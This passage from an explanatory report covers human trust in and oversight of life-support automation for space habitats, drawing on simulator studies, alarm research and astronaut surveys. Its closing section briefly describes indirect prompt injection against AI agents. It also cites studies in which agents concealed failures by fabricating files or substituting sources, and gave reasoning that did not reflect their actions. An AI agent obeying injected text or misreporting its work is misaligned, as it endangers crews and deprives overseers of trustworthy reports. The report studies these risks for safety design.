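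In the last block, students who had only received a diagnosis or a list of actions controlled oxygen considerably better than they had in the first. Those whose assistant had acted for them did slightly worse than at the start. Diagnosis did not get worse in any group. This supports Bainbridge's claim about manual skill more than her claim about knowledge, but the evidence is thin. The researchers found the effect by pooling the two less automated groups, and it was mostly a failure to improve. The students had also gone without manual control for only two hours, far too short a time to show how skills decay over months.

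The evidence on longer gaps is more encouraging. In an experiment on the Hull simulator, 17 of 25 trained participants returned after eight months without practice. Their performance showed no general decline, although they concentrated on the main task and neglected the others when faults were complex. Sauer found a similar pattern in six experiments on lost sleep, noise, isolation and long breaks. People nearly always kept up their performance on the main task, but strain affected some of the side tasks and how they searched for information. A crew could therefore pass a simple test of competence and still have little attention left for a second fault.

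Manzey's group in Berlin also tested 32 engineering students once by day and once from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half had an assistant that only diagnosed faults, and half had one that also acted. Students with the more automatic assistant identified faults as quickly at night as by day, but they were noticeably slower at night once they lost it. Students who had used the simpler assistant had no extra trouble. The results were statistically borderline (p = 0.05 for the speed of diagnosis and below 0.09 for oxygen control). The experiment is also weak evidence about how someone just woken by an alarm would perform, which is the more likely case in a habitat.

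### Looking at the right gauge and missing the error

A person also has to notice that the automation needs replacing. In the Berlin experiments, the assistant eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, and a few clicks would have brought up the readings that contradicted it.

Manzey and colleagues recount two earlier experiments on this by Bahner and colleagues, from 2008. The first, with 24 participants, deliberately exposed some of them to wrong diagnoses during training. They later checked the assistant more thoroughly than participants who had seen only correct ones. Overall, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in that experiment and 75% did in the other. The later experiments gave these results:

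| Experiment | Condition | Went along with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first | Assistant had always been right | 18 of 42 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second | Assistant had always been right | 9 of 44 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second | Assistant had been wrong once before | 2 of 44 |
| Day and night sessions | By day | 7 of 16 |
| Day and night sessions | After more than 20 hours awake | 1 of 16 |

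The faults were not especially hard to diagnose. In the first experiment, 13 of the 14 students who worked by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly. The researchers had also told the assisted students that the assistant could be wrong and instructed them to check.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They spent no longer on each reading than when the assistant was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation just after the decision and asked people what they had seen. Eleven people had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Five of them had looked at all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not report the values correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the diagnosis implied, although the gauge had shown a much lower one.

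This is a problem for any procedure that relies on a crew member checking the data before giving consent. A log would show that they had opened the right displays even though the check was worthless. It may help to ask people, before they look at a gauge, what it should read if the diagnosis is right. That would at least make them compare the reading with their prediction, though these experiments did not test it.

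Seeing an earlier failure helped a good deal. Students who had seen one kept checking more of the necessary readings (97% against 92%) for the rest of the session, even as their trust recovered. But the second experiment produced only 11 errors, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The longest gap between the two failures was also only about two hours, which is too short to show how often a crew would need reminding during a six-month stay.

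At night, sleepy students checked more readings and took longer over them, apparently because they knew they were tired and wanted to avoid mistakes. This slowed their reactions on one of the side tasks. A crew breathing too much carbon dioxide might not compensate this way, because people often don't notice that their air is bad.

### Does more automation make its failure worse?

A higher degree of automation should make routine work easier but failures harder to handle, if people lose skill in whatever the machine does for them. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the effect on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

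The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated, then correlated that ranking with how well people did. A correlation of +1 means performance rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after the automation failed. Awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29).

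In six experiments, the more automated version chose or carried out actions as well as analysing information. The average correlation after a failure was −0.90 for these experiments, but only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the figure is weaker support for leaving the choice of action to people than it appears. Both were Berlin experiments on the cabin simulator: the one with 56 students and the one with sleep loss. In the first, students who received recommended actions and carried them out themselves did as well after losing the assistant as those who had received only a diagnosis. The second had no group with recommendations alone. These results suggest that people perform worse after a failure when the machine has been carrying out the actions, and they give no reason to avoid recommendations.

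Rank correlations also show only the direction of an effect. A consistent drop of 2% and a consistent drop of 50% would both score −1.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect in licensed crews working in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computer assistant. The researchers did not find the predicted changes in workload or in how crews handled a failure. Crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, contrary to the prediction.

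Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most convincing objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns the loss of the automation itself, but in the simulated plant a valve failed to close while the procedure assistant kept working. A working assistant may well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

They also question the measure of awareness, in which operators judged how important various readings were in the plant's current state. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test that side of the trade-off. However, the operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect, because they reported more trouble keeping track of the procedure when it was more automated.

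The final objection is that the experiment may have been too small, with eight crews in each condition. With eight pairs of results, a standard test has an 80% chance of finding a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences, which most people would call a very large effect. The Berlin experiments have the same weakness. The proportions of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis were 43%, 50% and 36% for the three assistants, from least to most automated. With 14 students in each group, the true figure for the most automated assistant could be anywhere from 50 points below that of the middle one to 20 points above it.

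The nuclear researchers have a broader case than this one experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, answer that their measure of awareness did respond to differences between scenarios. They also reanalysed three other simulator studies:

- In one from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. Experts picked out 17 probable cases of operators losing touch with the process. After examining them, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.
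- An earlier experiment with automated procedures found that they made routine work more efficient, with no measurable cost after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure assistant.
- For a 1998 experiment, they tried to work out how automated each of six realistic scenarios was by counting what the controllers, protections and people did. Depending on how they counted, they could justify almost any ranking.

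The third is the most awkward for designers, because a rule about the degree of automation is of little use if experts can't agree which of two real systems is more automated.

Both sides' data can be right, because the experiments measured different things. The Berlin experiments could detect a large loss in newly trained students when their assistant disappeared. The 2019 experiment could detect a large change in how experts dealt with a plant fault while their assistant was still running. Neither could show how experts cope when automation they have relied on for a year suddenly stops, which is what a habitat designer most needs to know. Until someone tests this, the sensible course is to keep assistance available during equipment faults and train separately for losing it.

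### Showing what the automation is doing

Showing people what the automation is doing, which engineers call transparency, is one way to keep them aware of a process. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested it in three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of individual controllers, interlocks, protective functions and automatic sequences, and the crews performed better. In the third, automation took over the steps of whole procedures and had its own displays, but the crews did not perform better.

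The difference makes some sense, because a controller has a target, a reading and an output, which a person can take in at a glance. To follow an automated procedure, a person needs to know which step the machine has reached, why it chose that branch and what it will do next. Keeping up may take nearly as much attention as doing the work. Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983. If a computer decides faster and from more data than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She suggested that a computer which people must check in detail may have to use methods and a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

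In a habitat, each fan and valve should therefore show both its command and its measured state. When time allows, it may be better for an automated procedure, such as isolating a module, to pause at a few points so that a person can confirm the state of the hardware. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to software agents.

Display layout also matters. In the simulated spacecraft cabin, Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman (2002), in *Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management*, found that bringing related information together helped people check it and make decisions. A few basic readings should also reach the crew without passing through the computer. Bainbridge recommends directly wired instruments for the main information, because people used to computer-generated displays may be in trouble if these vanish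 in an emergency.

### NASA's 74-day run

NASA's experience shows that automation may leave people with little routine work. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues report in *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space* that the gas-transfer software in the 1997 chamber test ran continuously for 74 days (Dorais and colleagues count 73). It needed six to eight staff hours a week, for calibrating sensors and storing data.

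At eight hours a week, routine support over the 74 days comes to about 85 hours. The incinerator ran every fourth day for part of the test, which adds at most 108 hours at six hours a run, and four harvests at three hours each add 12. The total is at most about 205 hours, compared with 1,184 at the 16 hours a day of earlier tests. This comparison somewhat overstates how much work the software saved, because gas transfer was only one part of life support.

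The engineers no longer had to sit in a control room. They supervised from their offices between other tasks. Schreckenghost and colleagues concluded that people working this way need the system to notify them automatically of important events and give them a short summary with the details behind it. If the first person doesn't respond, the system should alert a backup.

The remaining work still required a good understanding of the automation. For example, an oxygen sensor gives false high readings while an engineer calibrates it. Unless the engineer takes the sensor offline first, the software responds by removing oxygen that the chamber needs. A flow controller also turned out to have reversed signals, so that 1 meant no flow. The team wrote a workaround into the software to avoid the cost of refitting the controller. Anyone who later commanded that controller directly would have needed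 to know about the reversal, so a habitat's manual instructions should list every such workaround.

The run shows that automation can save a lot of labour for months at a time. It did not test Bainbridge's concern, because the people in charge were engineers who knew the system well and had support at hand. Nobody removed the software at the end to see how well a crew could manage without it.

### Practice on the real system and in simulators

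Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. In a habitat, the time to harm can determine which functions the crew may practise on the real equipment. They should not practise on a real leak, but they can practise controlling the scrubbers. If a trainee's mistakes stop the scrubbers from removing any carbon dioxide for half an hour, its level rises by about 0.05 kPa. That is harmless if the level was normal beforehand, and the automatic alarm stays on throughout.

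| Fault | Time available | How to practise | What the crew should be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubber failure | About 16 hours | On the real system, for half an hour at a time | Hold carbon dioxide steady by hand and find the cause without the assistant |
| Circulation failure in the small compartment | About 3 hours | With an unannounced alarm at night | Wake up, move to a larger space and restart the airflow |
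| Hole of 1 square centimetre | About 40 minutes | In a simulator, then by walking through the real modules | Search for the hole with the main display switched off |
| Hole of 10 square centimetres | About 4 minutes | With real masks and hatches, until it is automatic | Put on a mask, then check that the automatic closure has worked |

The last row follows Bainbridge's advice on fast failures. People can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they need no thought, but only if the training covers every kind of failure that calls for such a response. Learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic simulator, but a very simple one is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, so a laptop simulator of the air system would be well worth its small weight.

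How often each person practises depends on the number of people who have to stay competent:

weeks between sessions = people per function × functions ÷ sessions per week

The example habitat has to keep six functions working, from carbon dioxide removal to power. If all four crew members practise all six and the crew hold one session a week between them, each person returns to a given function every 24 weeks. With one session per person per week, the interval drops to six weeks. At half an hour each, those four weekly sessions would take two hours, or 7% of the 28 hours a week that a crew would have for maintenance and monitoring under the Mars schedule cited earlier, which seems a reasonable amount of time.

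No experiment has established the right interval. The eight-month result suggests that six weeks is short enough for people to retain basic control of a simple system. It is weaker evidence for complicated faults, where even those participants had less attention to spare.

### Rotation, fault drills and staffing

The crew could practise more often by specialising. If two people were assigned to each function instead of four, each person would practise every three weeks instead of every six. But if each person is unavailable 10% of the time, both specialists would be unavailable 1% of the time. With three people per function, all three would be unavailable 0.1% of the time, and each would practise every four and a half weeks. These percentages assume that absences are independent, but bad air or a shared spacewalk would make people unavailable together. Three people per function is probably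 better for air and pressure, and two may be enough for cooling if it fails slowly.

Maintenance should rotate as well. The six to eight hours a week that crews spent on it in NASA's test were mostly work with real sensors and data, which keeps knowledge of a system fresh in a way that watching a screen does not. If the same engineer always does the maintenance, the others lose that benefit.

Drills have to include failures of both the equipment and the automation. In some, a valve should jam while the assistant keeps working, and in others the assistant should go offline or give a wrong diagnosis that the other readings contradict. Bainbridge warns against making the real computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The crew can avoid this loss of trust by running false diagnoses only in announced simulator sessions, although people who expect one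 will probably catch it more often than they would in real life.

The crew can't rehearse every fault because, as Bainbridge notes, nobody can simulate one that nobody has thought of. She therefore recommends teaching general strategies, and finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Drills on faults that the manual doesn't cover would be good practice in using these strategies. In one such drill, two sensors could disagree after a repair that the log doesn't mention.

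The main staffing problem is covering the nights. A four-person crew can hardly keep someone awake at a display around the clock, and that person's attention would slip within about half an hour anyway. It is better to let everyone sleep and rely on loud alarms that call a second person if the first doesn't answer. Each evening, the crew could spend ten minutes reviewing trends in air, pressure and power, so that whoever wakes to an alarm already knows roughly what the system was doing.

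## Matching trust to reliability

People who can run a system by hand must still judge when to take over from the automation, and that judgement depends partly on how much they trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust automation too much may fail to step in, like the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who followed a faulty navigation system for about a day in 1995 until the ship ran aground. People may also refuse useful automation if they trust it too little, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers.

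Trust needs to match reliability in each situation as well as on average. Suppose a carbon dioxide controller is excellent while its sensor works and useless once the sensor drifts. A crew who always trust it "about 90%" may be right on average, but they trust it slightly too little while the sensor works and far too much after it drifts. Lee and See therefore argue that trust should also be specific, so that it follows each function separately and changes when conditions do.

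### Measuring what people do

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and the two can differ. A crew may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but be too busy to do without it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, still describe the match between reported trust and actual use as unclear. Questionnaire scores can even predict the opposite of what people do. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency scale noticed 53% of the automation's failures, while low scorers noticed only 19%.

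A better measure uses two rates: how often people follow the automation when it is right, and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Suppose two crews each receive 100 diagnoses from an assistant that is right 80% of the time.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct diagnoses followed | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
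| All diagnoses followed | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right decisions | 92 | 68 |

(The last row assumes that a crew who reject a wrong diagnosis find the right one, and that a crew who reject a correct diagnosis get it wrong.)

Both crews report trust that matches the assistant's reliability, and both follow it equally often, so nobody could tell them apart from a questionnaire or a usage log. But crew B can't tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, and would make 80 right decisions if they followed every diagnosis. If following a wrong diagnosis does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, crew B should instead ignore the assistant completely. Their mixture of following and rejecting is never the best policy, although it may look like healthy scepticism.

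The rate at which a crew follow wrong diagnoses is hard to measure in service because a good assistant is rarely wrong. If it errs once in 100 diagnoses, a crew would need about 2,000 diagnoses to see 20 errors. A simulator can supply wrong diagnoses much faster, as the Berlin experiments on the simulated cabin did, but 20 is still a small sample. If a crew follow 4 of the 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

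### Experiments on a simulated pasteurizer

Much of the early evidence on how trust changes comes from a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Operators ran its pumps and heater by hand or gave them to automatic controllers, and rated their trust as they gained experience. John Lee and Neville Moray introduced faults, and Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that each fault affected trust over several runs rather than all at once. According to Lee and See, trust fell and then recovered if the fault was temporary. If the fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

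A simple equation captures this inertia:

new trust = old trust + k × (deserved trust − old trust)

Here k is the fraction of the gap between actual and deserved trust that closes in each run. Suppose k is 0.4, trust starts at 80 out of 100, and a fault means the controller deserves only 30. Trust drops to 60 after one run, 48 after two and 41 after three. If engineers then repair the controller and it deserves 80 again, trust takes five more runs to come within about three points of 80. The operator therefore trusts the controller too much during the fault and too little after the repair.

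Trust can recover more slowly than this, or only partly. Lee and Moray found that trust did not fully return when reliability did, and Lee and See suggest that people who have switched to manual control can no longer see how well the automation works. A crew that has stopped using a controller gets no new evidence for trusting it again. Running the controller with its output disconnected would provide that evidence and also test whether a repair has worked.

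People also react more strongly to failures than to successes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports this from an experiment in which 75 people completed 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid. In the equation, k would be larger when trust falls than when it rises.

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it did not affect the plant's performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components. A habitat crew might therefore stop trusting a good scrubber controller because its display flickers, while still trusting the oxygen controller beside it. Operators also monitored automation less when they trusted it more, which makes excessive trust hard to correct.

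Lee and See report that a small but unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one. This is reasonable, because a crew can correct for a gauge that always reads 0.1 kPa too high, but not for one whose error varies unpredictably.

### Why people keep manual control

Lee and Moray found that operators tended to choose manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeded their trust in the automatic controllers. In Lee's thesis, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. Trust alone accounts for less than those percentages, because the model also included individual biases, and models of this type usually also use a person's earlier choices.

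Self-confidence can be badly calibrated too. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though its performance was based on their own behaviour and therefore matched theirs exactly.

In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report the most worrying result for a habitat. When a fault disabled automatic control, operators switched to manual, as they should. But when a disturbance made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and some kept manual control until the plant failed catastrophically. Switching took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain why so few switched. Before taking manual control of a scrubber, a crew should therefore agree on a carbon dioxide reading at which they will reconsider that decision,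 for example by checking whether the controller's fault has cleared.

Two later replications cast some doubt on how far these results generalise. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the pasteurizer and repeated Muir and Moray's experiment twice. The six original operators kept the pumps in automatic 12% of the time. In the replications, each with 12 students, the figures were 64% and 27%. Only the original experiment paid a bonus, which may explain part of the difference.

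Muir and Moray had found a strong link between trust and use of the automation, but in the second replication the correlation was only 0.09. Operators did use the automation less when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, but the difference was small (25% of the time against 31%). Average use was 27%, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. If every run had been either entirely automatic or entirely manual, the standard deviation would have been about 44, so people nearly always chose one or the other. In a group like this, a small difference in trust may change the behavior of only the few people who are close to switching.

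### False alarms and missed alarms

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong or stay silent during an emergency, and people respond to these errors differently. After many false alarms, they become slow to act when an alarm sounds. After a missed emergency, they stop trusting silence and go back to watching the gauges. Experiments by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley in 2007 suggest that false alarms do broader damage, because they made people both slower to act on alarms and less willing to rely on silence. Misses seemed to affect only people's reliance on silence.

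Patient monitors in intensive care produce many false alarms. In 2013, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded the monitor alarms of 461 patients in five adult units in San Francisco for 31 days. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. The team reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89% of them false. The share was this high partly because real emergencies are rare.

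Alarm fatigue is the loss of response that follows frequent alarms that need no action. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that 87% of the alarms about patients in intensive care needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond when they had recently heard more of these alarms. They may have been busier at those times, so the study doesn't prove that the useless alarms caused the delay.

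Hospitals can remove many of these alarms. Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms on a cardiac ward by 89%, mainly by changing the monitors' default limits and settings, though this was a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Bonafide's team later ran a randomised trial on eight hospital units, with staff on half the units meeting to discuss the patients with the most alarms. The patients they discussed had nearly 100 fewer alarms a day than patients they didn't discuss, but alarm rates for whole units hardly changed. Changing the default settings probably works better because it reaches every patient. Neither result shows that staff became better at responding to real emergencies, which a habitat would need.

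A habitat designer should count the crew's response as part of the alarm's performance. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real leaks but has given so many false alarms that the crew responds properly to only 70% of its alarms. The crew then deals with about 69% of leaks. If a less sensitive detector catches 95% of leaks and the crew responds properly to 95% of its alarms, the crew deals with about 90%.

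Misses matter most at night, because a sleeping crew relies entirely on the alarm and can't compensate for an unreliable one by watching the gauges. A second alarm with its own sensor is the better safeguard, but only if it doesn't add many false alarms.

### Daphne

Daphne is a virtual assistant that helps a crew detect, diagnose and resolve life-support faults when Earth is too far away to help in time. Josan (2024) reports two tests of Daphne in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*. In the laboratory test, 12 people worked alone. According to the companion paper, *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy*, they were university students, and each dealt with five simulated faults.

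The second test took place in HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews live in isolation to simulate space missions. Sixteen people with astronaut-like backgrounds used Daphne during four 45-day missions, both alone and in crews of four.

| Setting | Participants | Mean trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.7 | 2.8 |
| HERA, working alone | 16 | 26.0 | 3.0 |
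| HERA, working in crews of four | 16 | 30.6 | 3.1 |

The scores come from a standard questionnaire with items on both trust and distrust. Researchers combine these items in different ways, so the scores are more useful for comparing the settings than for deciding whether trust was high. Even that comparison is weak, because the habitat crews trusted Daphne 4.7 points less than the students did when both worked alone, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.1, so it could easily be chance.

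If working in a group does raise trust, the reason matters. Crewmates may have noticed more evidence that Daphne was right, or only reassured one another. If one person looked at the raw readings before hearing the diagnosis, at least one judgement would be independent.

Josan writes that virtual assistants have already improved people's performance in safety-critical work where time is short. But a habitat designer needs to know more than how well people perform when the assistant works. To show whether a crew were right to trust Daphne, a test would have to include wrong diagnoses and measure how often the crew followed them. A crew with a score of 26 might do better on that test than one with a score of 31.

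### What spaceflight personnel would hand over

Astronauts have fairly clear preferences about AI, though few have answered surveys about it. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) sent a survey to 123 people in NASA's astronaut and analog astronaut offices. Analog astronauts live in simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-five people, most of them analog astronauts, completed the survey. About 30% of those who started it had been to space.

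No survey respondent preferred a fully autonomous AI. The most popular role in the scenarios was an "assistant" that carries out commands under supervision. Respondents accepted the least risk of AI failure in life support, navigation and emergency response, and more in scientific experiments. Nearly all wanted a human override available at all times, and all wanted to help develop and train any system they would fly with.

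With so few replies, percentages from the survey could be off by up to about 18 points, even if the people who replied were typical. They may not have been, since people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer.

The preferences are also too general for a designer to use directly. In one scenario, 92% of respondents wanted an AI that was at least 99% free of errors. But a 1% error rate may be harmless when the AI sets a fan speed and intolerable when it controls a valve that vents to vacuum. Similarly, a crew's insistence on an override does not determine whether the crew or the machine should act first.

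One respondent commented that the acceptable risk depends on whether a person could step in before the AI did permanent damage, which is close to comparing response time with time to harm. Another would be more comfortable with a system that outperformed humans, even if its decisions weren't fully explainable. That is a minority view in this survey, since up to 84% wanted fully explainable decisions.

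In *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight*, Wojdecka, Balint and Platt (2025) drew on interviews with 25 specialists, including flight surgeons, engineers and people from astronaut training, for a project on medical care in deep space. They would give software round-the-clock monitoring, calculation and pattern recognition, and leave improvisation and ethical judgement to people. This division resembles the 1951 Fitts list, except that it assigns pattern recognition to software rather than people.

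Their more original point is that a medical system also needs to assess how far to rely on the astronaut, who may be in pain, short of sleep or short of oxygen. In a habitat, that might mean asking a second person to confirm commands when the air has been bad for hours. The system's assessment could also be wrong, so it should bring in another person rather than lock the first one out.

### Comparing the remedies

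Designers can help a crew calibrate their trust by displaying the automation's confidence, letting them experience its failures in training, or showing its track record. None of these methods has been tested on a long mission, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

Some experimental evidence directly supports confidence displays. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, brightness on a display showed how reliable each source of information was, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested 30 pilots in a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see how the aid's confidence was changing had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

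In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, showing an AI's confidence helped people trust its predictions to the right degree but did not make their final decisions more accurate. One likely reason is that people had too little evidence of their own to correct a doubtful prediction, so a habitat display should suggest a check when confidence is low. The stated confidence must also match the system's actual accuracy, so that about nine in ten of the diagnoses marked "90%" are correct.

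The evidence that experiencing failures helps is more relevant to habitats, because the Berlin experiments used life-support faults. People who had seen the assistant fail were less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Honest briefings also help. Lee and See report that pilots who knew a display predicting aircraft positions was imperfect divided their attention better between it and the raw data. People who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it after its first mistake.

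A track record has the weakest experimental support of the three, although engineers value it highly. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, call a long history of use perhaps the most effective source of trust in complex software. Such a history is hard to get. NASA originally planned to let a program called Remote Agent control the Deep Space One probe for its whole mission, but cut this to partial control during two weeks when little was at stake. The caution was justified, because an error that testing had missed made the software lock up in flight. But software that managers never trust with a mission can't build up a history, just as the pasteurizer's operators couldn't regain trust in controllers they had stopped using.

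A record can also be misleading. After 300 decisions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ten thousand routine fan adjustments are almost no evidence of how the same software handles a leak. Lee and See recommend showing how past performance depends on the situation, so the display might list results separately for normal operation, sensor failures and emergencies, with the number of cases for each.

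If a programme could adopt only one remedy, simulated failures would be the best choice because they also produce the data for measuring reliance. Adding a record of the automation's past performance takes little effort.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Designers can increase people's trust in automation without making it safer. Lee and See describe studies in which more realistic images made people rely more on an aid that pointed out targets, and detailed pictures made pilots more likely to follow a system's advice blindly, although neither change improved the advice. They therefore tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They add that simple automation people understand may sometimes be a better choice than more capable automation they don't.

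A habitat programme could set a target for each of the two reliance rates, for example by asking crews to follow at least 95% of correct diagnoses and no more than 10% of wrong ones in the simulator. A crew who miss only the first target need more reason to trust the assistant, and a crew who miss only the second need more reason to doubt it. A crew who miss both, as crew B would, need better evidence for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, and changing their overall level of trust won't help.

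## What changes when the controller is an AI agent

Nearly all the automation that crews have learned to trust or distrust follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. It keeps a gas at its target level, closes a valve when pressure drops or pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground. An AI agent instead receives information about the situation largely as text, acts through tools such as a command that sets a fan's power, and uses the result to choose its next action. This may let it handle faults that no rule covers, but it can also fail in ways that a conventional controller can't.

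### Five differences from a conventional controller

| | Conventional controller | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | A few outputs, each within fixed limits | Any sequence of commands that its tools allow |
| Instructions | Setpoints and mode switches | Text, which may arrive mixed with the data it has to read |
| Unfamiliar faults | Keeps to its rules, even if they no longer fit, or drops to its fallback | Forms an explanation and improvises, well or badly |
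| Reports | A log that software writes as events occur | A log, plus an account that the model composes |
| Several copies | Tend to fail together on the same input | Tend to fail together too, and one misleading message can reach them all |

A controller that operates one scrubber fan can run it too fast or too slowly, and engineers can test both cases. An agent that chooses among 20 commands at each of ten steps has about 10 trillion possible sequences, so engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them.

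An AI agent may not even do the same thing when given the same task twice. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) asked an agent 40 questions about a gas turbine's control logic, three times each. The agent made from 0 to 31 database calls per question. On average, two runs of the same question shared only 61% of the components they retrieved.

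A conventional controller receives readings and commands through separate inputs, so it can't process a reading as a command. An AI agent may receive both as text, so anyone who can add words to a message, maintenance log or data feed that the agent reads can try to give it commands. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

An agent's account of its own work also needs checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite experiments in which agents that could not do a task concealed this, for example by fabricating a file or substituting another source. They also cite evidence that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. An ordinary log can be wrong if a sensor fails, but an agent's account could also include a plausible description of a reading that nobody took.

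NASA already assumes that computers running identical software can all fail together, so the problem with using copies of an agent is partly an old one. Taking a vote among three copies would catch some random slips, but far fewer errors caused by a mistaken belief from training or a message that all three had read. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists correlated failure among the drawbacks of having several agents work together.

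### Faults that nobody planned for

AI agents are most attractive for handling faults that no procedure covers. The space station averaged about 1.7 faults a year that needed urgent diagnosis by experts on the ground, and three to four a year while it was new. At the higher rate, a crew spending six months in a new habitat would face about two such faults. Ground teams bring more than 80 specialists to these problems, but a crew of four generalists on the way to Mars would have to start diagnosing them without that help.

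NASA has asked companies about onboard software that combines physical models, expert knowledge and machine learning to support a crew's own diagnosis, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*. A NASA presentation, *From Space to Street*, proposes that onboard systems automate as much as they safely can, the crew act as sensors and flexible problem solvers, and ground teams handle whatever isn't urgent.

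Industrial plants have a similar problem on a smaller scale. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes operators who, during a flood of alarms, must match incomplete evidence to the plant's layout before they can choose a recovery procedure. It proposes language-model agents because they can reason about such a situation without a large set of past examples. A conventional diagnostic program usually needs either those examples or a rule for the fault. The agent would still need accurate information about the plant, and separate tools would check an action before it was carried out.

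The space station's false ammonia alarm of 2015 shows what an agent might do for a crew. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) works through a similar case:

1. The agent tells the crew to move to a safe area and confirm that everyone is clear.
2. A diagnostic service ranks three explanations: a real leak, a sensor or data error, and some other fault in the cooling system.
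3. The agent gathers evidence from the crew and an inspection robot, and the service updates the ranking.
4. The crew authorise any action, and conventional software carries it out.
5. The agent may report that the evidence points to an instrument fault, but it may not declare the module safe. That takes an independent measurement of the air and confirmation from the crew.

In 2015, ground controllers did most of the diagnostic work. This arrangement would give much of that work to the agent, but people with a separate instrument would still make the dangerous decision of whether to go back in. But it is a proposal, and it provides little evidence of how often an agent would rank the explanations correctly.

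### Trials in plants, buildings and spacecraft

Agents have already worked on real equipment, usually with narrow authority.

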